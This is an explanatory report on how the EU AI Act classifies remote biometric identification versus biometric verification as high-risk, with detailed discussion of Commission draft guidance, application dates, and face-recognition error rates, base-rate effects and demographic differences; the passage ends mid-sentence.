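# Remote biometric identification and identity verification in the EU AI Act's high-risk list

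## The EU rule and the terms it depends on

Biometric systems recognise people by physical or behavioural traits such as their face, fingerprints, voice or way of walking. Biometric identification establishes who a person is by comparing their biometric data with data stored in a database, while biometric verification confirms that a person is who they claim to be. The high-risk list in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) includes remote biometric identification, which is identification without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance, but the same entry excludes biometric verification.

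Once the rules apply, a company that sells face-search software to police forces will have to meet a long set of requirements before putting it on the EU market. A company that sells the face check in a banking app will not have to meet them under this entry, even if both products use the same matching software.

### Four tiers

The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission, which proposed the law, describes four levels of risk on its *AI Act* overview page.

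The top category is the practices that the Act bans, of which the Commission counts nine. Several concern biometrics. For example, nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage, and employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions. The ban most relevant here covers real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with a few narrow exceptions.

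High-risk uses come next. Below them are uses that carry only transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfakes, where people have a right to know what they are dealing with. The Act leaves all other uses, which make up most AI, unregulated.

The "high-risk" label subjects an AI system to requirements but does not prohibit it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The requirements are meant to ensure that the system performs accurately and that its makers have assessed and reduced the risks.

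An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is product safety, which covers AI in products that already need outside safety certification, such as surgical robots. The second is Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The Commission can change the list only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and only under conditions that the Act sets. A biometric product that fits no entry in Annex III is therefore not high-risk by that route. A product that falls outside one entry may still fall under another. For example, point 7(d), on migration and border control, has its own wording on recognising people and its own exception for the verification of travel documents.

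### What point 1(a) says

Point 1 of the EU AI Act's Annex III covers biometrics in three entries: (a) remote biometric identification, (b) systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, and (c) emotion recognition.

Entry (a) has two sentences. The first lists "remote biometric identification systems". The second, the verification exclusion, leaves out systems intended for biometric verification "the sole purpose of which is to confirm" that a specific person is who he or she claims to be. Article 3 of the Act defines identification as automated recognition that establishes someone's identity by comparison with the data of individuals in a database. Under the same article, verification is "one-to-one", includes authentication (such as logging in to an account), and uses biometric data that the person provided earlier.

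All three entries cover biometrics only "in so far as their use is permitted" under EU or national law. According to the European Commission, a listed system may still be unlawful to use, because its use must also comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, other EU legislation and national law. The Act leaves data protection law in place.

A shop that wants a ceiling camera to spot known shoplifters could break the law by switching it on, even if the vendor has met every high-risk requirement in the AI Act. Compliance with the Act allows the vendor to sell the camera for that purpose, but data protection law might still give the shop no valid ground for scanning the faces of everyone who walks in.

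### Templates, matching and timing

Most biometric systems work on templates, which are numerical representations of a face, fingerprint, voice or gait. The system converts a captured sample into a template and compares it with one or more stored templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match, so any system will sometimes be wrong. Four familiar uses show how the Act's other terms apply to this process.

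Unlocking a phone by face is an example of verification. The owner registers their face once, and the phone keeps a template of it. Each time someone looks at the screen, the phone compares the new face with that single record, which is one-to-one matching. The European Commission lists phone unlocking among the systems outside point 1(a).

At a passport gate, the traveller places a passport on the reader, claiming to be its holder, and looks into a camera. The gate compares the live face with the image on the passport's chip. This is also one-to-one matching, and it also falls outside the entry. But the word "sole" matters here, because the gate may run a second comparison without the traveller noticing any difference. According to the Commission, if the gate simultaneously compares the traveller's face with a criminal database, such as one held by Interpol, the system carries out remote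 biometric identification.

A camera above a station entrance films everyone who passes. Software converts each face into a template and compares it with every record on a watchlist, a database of people someone is looking for or wants to keep out. This is one-to-many matching. It is also real-time identification because capture, comparison and result follow one another without significant delay.

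A week after a fight at a football match, investigators take a face from the stadium's recordings and compare it with a database to identify the person. This is again one-to-many matching, but on recorded material. The Act calls it "post" remote biometric identification; "delayed identification" is a plainer name. The Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a high-risk system.

Point 1(a) covers both live identification and searches of old footage, because it does not mention time. Timing matters only because the ban in Article 5 is limited to real-time use. The European Commission's draft sets out the resulting rule for remote identification. If police use a system in real time in a publicly accessible space and no exception applies, the Act bans that use and high-risk status is irrelevant. If an exception does apply, the system is high-risk. It is also high-risk if the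 user is not a law enforcement body or if the identification is delayed.

One-to-one comparison is generally exempt from the high-risk category, and so is some one-to-many comparison. For example, the draft excludes a face scanner at a power plant's entrance that compares each arrival with the whole list of people allowed in. Those people knowingly step up to the scanner, so the identification is not remote.

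### Who decides the class

Before a biometric product reaches the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must decide whether it belongs on the high-risk list. No authority examines the product in advance to make that decision.

The test is the product's intended purpose. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission repeats the Act's definition of this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

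The Commission has tried to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk list through careful wording in their marketing. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid face searches will not help a company whose demonstration video shows one. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules will not help either, since the Commission would assess the parts together when they jointly serve a listed use.

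Most entries in Annex III cover systems "intended to be used" for something, but the first sentence of point 1(a) lacks those words. The omission probably makes little difference in practice, because the Act defines a remote biometric identification system as one "for the purpose of identifying natural persons".

A buyer can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. Suppose a stadium buys a face-verification gate for season-ticket holders and later sets the software to search crowd footage for troublemakers. The stadium began as a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system, but this change would give it the obligations of a provider under Article 25.

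Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, can review a provider's classification of a system after the fact and order the provider to make the system comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities find the right systems to check, and the verification exclusion does little to help them. A provider that uses the Act's other way to avoid high-risk classification, the filter exemption in Article 6(3), must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, but a provider that concludes its product is verification doesn't have to make such an entry.

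### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

Having an officer check each face recognition match before anyone acts on it does not affect whether the system is on the high-risk list. Police forces that use face recognition often stress this check, and it may be good practice. But the European Commission reasons that classification depends on what the system is for, which a person checking the output does not change. Human oversight is also one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it would be strange if meeting it exempted a system from the rest.

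Human involvement can matter in one place, the filter exemption. A system that is on the list escapes high-risk status if it does no more than one of four modest things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
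- prepare the ground for an assessment.

What people do before and after the system runs helps show whether its own role is that small. But the Commission says that a provider cannot earn the exemption just by requiring human involvement, and that output amounting to a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is more than preparatory. A search that gives an investigator a probable name looks very much like such output, so an ordinary police face search seems unlikely to qualify. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour, reliability or movements.

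### Where the guidance and the dates stand

Much of the detail above comes from guidelines that are still a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue them, with practical examples, by February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and released a draft for consultation on 19 May, as Duball (2026) reported for the privacy association IAPP in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gave 23 June as the closing date for comments. A later notice, Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave 23 July, which may reflect an extension.

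The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. In late November it was still publishing drafts of related documents, including a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Comments on the template are open until 15 January 2027.

Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be law. The European Commission states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Their examples are good evidence of how the Commission interprets point 1(a), and national authorities will probably rely on them, but a court could interpret it differently.

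The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year, with different parts applying from different dates. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July and moved the start of those duties to 2 December 2027.

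Its preamble gives late technical standards and late preparations by national governments as the reasons. The standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two European standards bodies responsible missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

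According to the European Commission's draft, the Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The ban on real-time identification by police has applied since February 2025. A police force that searches recorded footage for a face today must follow data protection law and national law, but the Act's high-risk duties will not bind it before December 2027.

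## How one-to-one and one-to-many matching work and go wrong

How often a biometric system picks out the wrong person depends heavily on how many records it compares with each face.

### From photograph to decision

Recognition starts with a reference image that the system already holds, such as a passport photo or a mugshot, and a new image from a camera. Software finds and aligns the face in each image, a neural network produces a template from each, and the system compares the two templates (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests face recognition software from developers around the world.

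Besides matching, verification systems often check the quality of the picture and require a new one if it is bad. They also check for attacks, such as someone holding up a photograph of the account's owner.

The similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person. Developers choose their own scales, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Grother gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which one recent algorithm scored at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on either scale. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same photos.

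In verification, the system accepts the person if the score reaches the threshold. In a search, it ranks all the records by score. The operator can set it to return only records above a threshold, which suits a live watchlist or a boarding gate. It can also return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, for a person to review. Police investigations have historically used these ranked candidate lists, according to NIST.

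### Four kinds of error

Each task can go wrong in two ways, and each of the four error rates has a different denominator.

| Rate | Cases it covers | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Comparisons between two different people | The score reaches the threshold |
| False non-match rate | Comparisons between two images of one person | The score falls below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate | Searches for people who are not in the database | At least one record reaches the threshold |
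| Miss rate (false negative identification rate) | Searches for people who are in the database | The correct record does not reach the threshold |

The first two rates describe one-to-one matching, and the last two describe one-to-many searches. None of them measures the share of alerts that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the people searched are in the database.

If a system returns a candidate list without applying a threshold, it lists the eight or fifty nearest faces even if the person in the picture is not in the database. In that case, every candidate is wrong, the false positive identification rate is 100%, and only a human investigation can clear the people on the list.

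Where a system uses a threshold, raising it lets fewer strangers through but misses more genuine matches, and lowering it does the reverse. A bank might accept more failed logins in return for fewer break-ins. The operator of a watchlist might choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than the staff can check. The same threshold normally applies to everyone, because the system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the picture.

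### Why the size of the database matters

Consider a search for someone who is not in the database. The system gets it right only if every record stays below the threshold. If the false match rate is f, a single record stays below it with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N records stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

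false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

At a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Records in the database | Searches for absent people that return a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

As long as the false positive rate of a one-to-many search is small, it grows in proportion to the database, so ten times as many records produce about ten times as many false positives. At higher rates the growth levels off, because a search that returns five wrong people counts as one failed search, just as a search that returns one does.

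The largest mugshot database in NIST's tests has 12 million entries. Keeping false positives to 0.1% of searches in a database that size would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion comparisons. The usual remedy is to raise the match threshold as the database grows, but this also makes the system more likely to miss people who are in it.

### Where the formula fails

Real comparisons are not fully independent. If the software handles someone's face badly, that person is more likely to falsely match many records at once. An identical twin in the database can produce a false match at almost any workable threshold. Because errors cluster in this way, the average rate in a large database is lower than the formula predicts, but some people get far more than their share of the errors.

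Many search systems make N separate comparisons and sort the scores, but NIST describes two exceptions. One is that some developers adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search, so that a match scores higher when it stands out. In NIST's hypothetical example, the top score rises from 9.81 to 10, while the next two fall from 6.6 and 6.0 to 5.0 and 4.8.

Other developers build an index that links similar templates, and the software follows the links towards the nearest face without examining most of the database. This is faster. In some of these systems, the false positive rate also stays roughly flat as the database grows. But deleting a person from the index may not be simple, and scores become harder to interpret because they depend on who else is enrolled.

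The formula is therefore a reasonable starting point for plain search systems but a poor guide to some advanced ones. Buyers cannot safely predict a product's search performance from its one-to-one results, and NIST recommends testing one-to-one and search performance separately.

### A crowd and a gate

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a station camera in a day, and software compares each face with a watchlist of 1,000 people. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, the false positive identification rate is about 0.1%, so about 100 people trigger a false alert. If ten people on the watchlist also walk past and the software identifies nine of them, the operators receive about 109 alerts, of which about 8% are correct.

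The software in this example wrongly flags only one in a thousand unlisted passers-by, but most of its alerts are still wrong because unlisted people outnumber listed ones by about 10,000 to one. With a watchlist of 10,000 and the same ten people to find, there would be about 1,000 false alerts, and fewer than 1% of alerts would be right. If a stricter threshold cut the false match rate to one in ten million per comparison, the system might catch only seven of the ten people, two fewer than before. With the original watchlist, there would then be about ten false alerts, and roughly 40% of alerts would be right.

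NIST also gives a smaller example, in which a casino looks for 500 known cheats among 10,000 visitors a day. At the same false match rate, the casino should expect five false positives a day. Staff could check these by taking more photos, comparing the faces themselves, or looking at the visitor's car and companions. NIST also cites the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that a system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid generated thousands of false-positive matches.

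EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in its guide *Remote biometric identification* (2023) that "one-to-many" understates what such a camera does. It prefers "many-to-many" because the system scans everyone in view, even when the police are looking for only one person. The crowd calculation supports that description, because the number of false alerts depends on the size of both the crowd and the list.

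It also matters whether a published error rate is per search or per comparison. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024) report in *Face Recognition* that state-of-the-art systems reach accuracy above 95% in crowded, uncontrolled scenes at a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. The station would get about ten false alerts a day if that rate is per search, and about 9,500 if it is per comparison and the watchlist has 1,000 entries.

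A passport gate makes only one comparison per traveller. Suppose 100,000 travellers use the gates and ten of them carry a stranger's passport. At a false match rate of one in a million, the chance that the gates accept even one of the ten is about one in 100,000. Real impostors would have a better chance, because they can choose the passport of someone who looks like them or obtain one with a morphed photo, which blends two faces so that both people resemble it. The error an honest traveller faces is a false non-match, which usually means a second attempt or a queue for a staffed desk.

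Besides the number of comparisons, the contrast depends on who is likely to be in the database and whom an error harms. Some airlines board passengers by searching for each face among the people booked on the flight, which is one-to-many matching. As NIST points out, nearly everyone who steps up to a boarding camera is in the database, while almost no one who walks past a stadium's watchlist camera is. A false positive at boarding could let a stowaway on to the plane, which would mainly harm the airline. At the stadium, a false positive could get a bystander thrown out or detained.

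### NIST's latest results

NIST tests verification on several sets of photographs. It fixes the false match rate and measures how often each algorithm fails to match two images of the same person. The figures below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a software vendor's summary of NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. The median covers one algorithm per developer, and NIST listed 451 developers.

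| Images compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
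| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The test that compares visa and border photos most closely resembles a passport gate. Out of 100,000 genuine travellers, the best algorithm would wrongly reject about 140 and the median one about 780. These shares are small, but a wrong rejection could be serious for someone locked out of a service with no alternative. The gap between the best and median algorithms is much wider for difficult images, so the choice of product matters most where conditions are poor.

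The newest search results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reported that its algorithm ranked first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshot identities. It said the algorithm also ranked first in the visa and border test, with over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

In July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In February 2023, IDEMIA's software reached 99.88% correct matches with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. These results come from earlier rounds of NIST's tests, and the best systems today are probably more accurate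 than either.

Grother gave a more informal demonstration in June 2026. NIST enrolled a 2004 portrait of him among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using pictures taken between 2003 and 2021. The correct record came first, with a high score, even for a picture with the head turned 90 degrees. The searches did less well on a few harder pictures. One did not return the right record in the first 50 results, and for another picture only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. A test of one man's face shows little about error rates, but older software would have struggled with many of these pictures.

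According to Grother, a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the new image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Grother adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and differences between demographic groups. Nearly everyone who walks past the station camera is missing from the database, so a search for them does not meet these conditions.

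Grother attributes the high scores between supposedly different people in the mugshot test partly to twins and siblings and partly to labelling errors that list one person under two identities. Some of the remaining false positives are therefore not really software errors.

### Differences by sex, age and origin

An average error rate can obscure large differences between groups. In 2019, NIST reported that false positive rates often varied across demographic groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred, while false negative rates often varied by less than a factor of three. In searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, NIST found more false positives for African American women. This did not happen with every algorithm, and the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

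False match rates still differ widely between demographic groups in NIST's newer material. One verification algorithm, using the same threshold for everyone, falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35. The figure was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. All the photographs were good frontal portraits.

NIST tested searches by running high-quality application photos against a database of about 350,000 people photographed at US borders. The people were born in four regions, and NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database produced a false positive. In one highlighted result, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, which would mean false positives in roughly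 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times higher. But NIST also highlights an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

Part of the difference arises because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave each East Asian woman more chances of a false match. But it held fewer West African women than East European women, so the number of records cannot explain West African women's higher false match rate. When NIST corrected for the number of records, one algorithm's estimated false match rate was about 60 times higher for West African women than for East European women, while another's was about four times higher.

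False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and similar origin, so the two causes can compound each other. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in ten million between men, and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who is not in the database then returns a false match about 18% of the time, against 0.8% for a man, even though women are the minority. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that differences between groups in one-to-one matching become larger in one-to-many searches when the affected group is present both in the database and among the people searched.

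These differences have two main causes. False positive rates vary because developers have trained their algorithms on too few faces from some groups and have not trained them to equalise the rates across groups. False negatives depend more on photography. Underexposure hides detail in darker skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures a very tall or very short person at an angle.

An operator can reduce false positives by setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, as NIST recommends, but that increases misses in every group. A better algorithm avoids some of those extra misses. NIST notes that some developers have addressed the differences between groups since 2019, and IDEMIA Public Security describes its latest entry as "top tier" for fairness in false positives.

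A higher false match rate for one group has different consequences in one-to-one and one-to-many matching. If a phone's face lock has a high false match rate for older women, an older woman's phone is less secure because another older woman may be able to unlock it. In a watchlist search, the same high rate leads to more false accusations against older women.

### Why poor footage does worse

In the table of verification results, the best algorithm failed to match 0.20% of mugshot pairs and 3.34% of pairs with a kiosk photo, at the same false match rate. The failure rate was about 17 times higher with kiosk photos, even though the people at the kiosks were cooperating. According to Neurotechnology, many of the kiosk images were taken from above or cut off part of the face, and some had other people in the background.

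A camera above a street or a shop door adds further problems because people look away, move, wear hats and stand in shadow, and a distant face may cover only a few dozen pixels. When a turned head hides half the face, or blur removes the detail around the eyes, the template made from the image is less similar to the one made from the person's passport photo, and the system misses the match.

Bad images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that comparing faces of only 32 by 24 pixels can give two different people a high similarity score. Turning the head sideways also raises the rates of both false matches and missed matches. A threshold that gives one false match in a million with passport photos may therefore give many more with CCTV images, and the operator could only find this out by testing on similar footage.

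Critics say NIST tests on images that are too good. NIST accepts that its collections cannot contain every kind of poor image, but replies that large demographic differences in false positives appear even with good ones. Poor images may enlarge or shrink those differences, depending on the algorithm, and researchers have not fully measured this. NIST's results are good evidence about passport gates and mugshot searches, but weaker evidence about police searches of street footage.

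A passport gate can prompt the traveller to take off a hat and look at the camera again. An investigator with a recording can only choose the clearest of the existing frames, and there may be no frame that shows the whole face.

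## The three conditions for remote biometric identification

A system's accuracy does not affect whether it is high-risk under point 1(a). A face search that made no errors would still be on the list if it met the definition of a remote biometric identification system, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission splits this definition into three conditions. The system's purpose must be biometric identification, it must work without the person's active involvement and "typically at a distance", and it must compare the person's data with a reference database. A system that fails any of them falls outside point 1(a).

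The definition is meant to be functional. According to the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, it applies whatever the technology, the process or the type of biometric data, so a vendor cannot avoid it by recognising people from their walk instead of their face. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, did not change the biometric definitions.

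### What counts as biometric data

Article 3 defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" and relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Its examples are facial images and fingerprint data. Many other traits can also be used. The list on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 15 Biometric identification* page includes voice, gait, body shape, posture, heart rate, blood pressure, odour and the way a person types. The Commission adds DNA, hand veins and electrical brain activity.

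The data must concern a living person. According to the Commission, software that compares a face from human remains with a database is therefore outside point 1, even though it works the same way as a police face search.

EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines biometric data more narrowly, requiring that the data also "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. The AI Act omits those words, and the Commission says the omission is deliberate, because the Act also regulates systems that use biometric data for purposes other than identification. For example, software that infers from a caller's tone of voice whether the caller is angry may be unable to tell one caller from another. If the Act used the GDPR's wording, the software's developer could argue that it processes no biometric data, and the Act's entry on emotion recognition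 would then miss many of the systems it was written for.

The preamble complicates this explanation. *Recital 14*, as published by the European Commission, calls for interpreting biometric data "in light of" the data protection definitions, which contain the words that the Act leaves out. But it also mentions categorisation and emotion recognition as uses of biometric data, which supports the wider reading. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the wider definition in Article 3 should prevail.

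Before the draft came out, Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) asked the Commission, in *Contribution to “targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk”*, whether two conflicting definitions now coexist in EU law, and whether the AI Act's definition takes precedence over the one in the directive on police data. In its explanation, the Commission more or less answers yes to the first question. It does not address precedence, but it may have little need to if each definition applies only within its own law.

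For point 1(a), the difference probably matters very little. A system meant to establish who someone is has to use data that can tell people apart, even though the definition no longer requires it. One of the Commission's examples of identification is a system that combines face, height, build, hair and eye colour, and gait, "allowing the unique identification of a person".

### Establishing who someone is

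A system can fail the identification condition by looking for something other than a bodily or behavioural trait, or by using such a trait to find out something other than who the person is.

The Commission gives several examples of software that helps to find or follow people:

| What the software looks for | Biometric identification? |
|---|---|
| A red scarf or a blue jacket | No |
| A car's number plate, shape, make or colour | No, even if the car is linked to a suspect |
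| Each use of a suspect's transport ticket | No |
| Clothing colour and body outline | No, if the software extracts and matches no biometric features |
| A fugitive's gait, compared with a stored gait profile | Yes |

Software that tracks a person through a city by their red scarf can reveal as much about their afternoon as software that tracks them by their gait. But the person can take off the scarf, and the software cannot distinguish them from anyone else wearing a similar one. A stored gait profile can still be used to identify them a month later and in another city.

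The body outline example is less secure than the others because Recital 15 lists both body shape and posture among the features that can identify people. The exclusion depends on how the software uses the outline, which someone watching the screen could not tell. Using the outline only to track a moving figure is not identification, but converting it into a template and matching it may be.

Tracking can count as identification even when the police already know the person's name. In the gait example, they know who the fugitive is, and the system finds that person in footage from nearby transport hubs. The Commission infers this from other parts of the Act, such as the exception to the real-time ban for locating suspects of certain serious crimes.

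The 2025 *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* stated more loosely that systems for tracking people "can also be included". The 2026 draft adds that the tracking must rely on biometric data and on a comparison with stored data. It is still unclear how this applies when a camera network has no profile of a suspect, but records an unknown man's walk at one camera and looks for the same walk at the next. The first recording serves much the same function as a stored profile, and it is hard to say why it should not count as one.

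Other systems process biometric data but are not meant to identify anyone. For example, immigration authorities may use software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to estimate which country or region they come from. The software compares the voice with a pool of samples, but its purpose is to support a claim about origin. The Commission places such software outside point 1(a) but warns that other entries in Annex III may apply.

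According to the Commission, a person can be identified without being named, because establishing civil identity is only one form of identification. It also counts what the Act calls "initial identification", in which police try to find out who a potential suspect is. This includes learning that an unknown person's biometric traces were already found at an earlier crime scene.

That position is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, where the Commission gives "establishing links between criminal cases based on biometric samples" as an example of processing that is not identification. If a fingerprint from a burglary matches an unnamed print from a burglary last year, the match can be described as both identification and case linking. The intended purpose might separate the two, since one search is meant to find a person and the other to link two cases. But then two vendors could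 sell the same search function, one for identifying suspects and the other for linking cases, and only the first would face the high-risk duties.

CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports a similar but more general complaint from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, which warned that several examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application of the Act.

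### Without active involvement

Whether a system is "remote" depends mainly on whether the person actively takes part, rather than on distance. The Commission gives the example of two systems in a metro station. Passengers who use their biometrics as a ticket walk up to a sensor to open the gate, so they are actively involved and the system is not remote. Surveillance cameras on the station's walls or ceiling recognise people who take no part in the process, so that system is remote, even if it uses the same matching software on the same passengers as the gate.

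The station operator could not change the second result by putting up signs, because the Commission considers it insufficient to inform people that a system is in use. They have to participate, for example by "actively and consciously presenting themselves in front of a sensor" installed in a way that encourages them to do so. This seems right, because passengers walk to the platform in the same way whether or not they have read the sign, and the camera recognises them either way.

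Under Recital 15, biometric identification is still identification whether or not the person has consented. The recital does not deal with active involvement, so a vendor might argue that passengers who sign a consent form have involved themselves in advance. This argument looks weak because, when the Commission discusses doors that open for registered residents, it mentions their agreement to register but also relies on their consciously presenting themselves at the entrance. A passenger who signed a form last year and now walks under a ceiling camera has agreed, but has not consciously presented themselves to the system.

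Conversely, a person can be actively involved without having much choice. For example, the Commission treats a suspect as actively involved when officers photograph them in custody. People therefore meet the test for active involvement if they knowingly take part in being recognised, even if they could not refuse.

Distance alone does not decide whether biometric identification is remote. A burglar who leaves a fingerprint on a window has touched it, but did not leave the print in order to be recognised, and the comparison happens later without them. The Commission concludes that the burglar is not actively involved. It reaches the same conclusion if the person is present but unconscious, so if an officer pressed an unconscious man's finger against a scanner, the identification would still be remote.

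Typing is a similar case. Software records the rhythm of a fraudster's typing and compares it with stored patterns. The fraudster is remote despite being in physical contact with the device. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts this with a person who steps up to a door or a computer sensor, who is not remote.

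People may also know that a camera is recording them but take no active part in being identified. A politician who gives a television interview, for example, knows they are being filmed. If the broadcaster later runs face and voice recognition over its archive to find every appearance by that politician, the Commission classes the system as high-risk because the politician is not actively involved in the search.

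The word "typically" in the definition allows for all these cases. Recital 17 also says that remote systems typically perceive several people at once, but this is not a further condition. Police who use one picture to identify one suspected burglar are still using remote biometric identification. However, people in a crowd are less likely to be actively involved. The Commission, for example, considers an officer's body camera remote when it films a demonstration with hundreds of participants, even though some of them may pass within arm's reach.

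The weakest part of the test is its reliance on how the operator installs the sensor. The 2025 guidelines referred to people stepping in front of a camera. The newer wording covers any sensor, which suits fingerprints and voices better, but neither version explains how much a layout must encourage participation. A marked spot in front of a screen is clear enough, but a camera over a doorway that everyone has to use is less clear, because people knowingly walk towards the camera but would use the doorway anyway. A software developer that wants to rely on active involvement would have to specify the arrangement in its instructions, since it may not know where a customer will mount the camera.

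### A reference database, even of one person

The Act does not define "reference database". The Commission's examples include a national database of missing persons, a private company's collection of voices, and the fingerprint system of the Schengen Information System, which European police and border authorities share. Pictures taken from the internet and indexed for searching can also qualify, because the database does not have to be an official register or a deliberate collection of identity records. Qualifying would not make the collection lawful, because the Act separately bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping.

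Biometric identification requires comparison with stored data. A scanner that captures a fingerprint from the surface and deeper layers of the skin, but does not compare it with any stored data, falls outside point 1(a).

Hogan Lovells suggests that the Commission's approach to reference databases could affect online services that remove child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with images already identified. Software that looks only for copies of a known picture would seem to fail the identification condition, because it recognises a file rather than a person. But searching new pictures for the face of an offender from an earlier picture does involve recognising a person, and the Commission lists that kind of comparison, with a database of suspects, as high-risk.

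According to the Commission, identification requires a comparison with all the database records that contain biometric references. Read literally, this could exclude systems that use an index to skip most records, or searches that an investigator has limited to men or to one region. Neither exclusion makes sense for a definition meant to apply regardless of the technology. A more sensible reading is that the system must search the database as a whole for a match, instead of going straight to the record of a claimed identity.

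The database may contain the data of only one person. For example, police looking for a missing child might make a template from a family photograph and compare it with every face in a day's recordings from a railway station. Each comparison involves one face and one record, as at a passport gate, but the search is still identification because its purpose is to find out which person in the footage, if any, is the child.

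The number of records compared therefore cannot distinguish identification from verification. The traveller at the passport gate has claimed an identity for the system to check, whereas nobody at the railway station has claimed to be the missing child. The station search falls outside the verification exclusion because its purpose is not to confirm a claimed identity. This holds even though the family's photograph might fit Article 3's description of verification as a one-to-one comparison with "previously provided" data, since the article does not specify who must have provided the data.

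The size of the database is also a poor guide to the risk of error. If the recordings show 100,000 different people but not the child, the software makes as many comparisons as it would when searching a database of 100,000 people for someone who isn't in it. The chance of a false match is therefore about the same, roughly 9.5% if the false match rate is one in a million.

### Any user and any place

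Nothing in the definition limits it to the police or to public spaces. The ban on real-time identification is much narrower:
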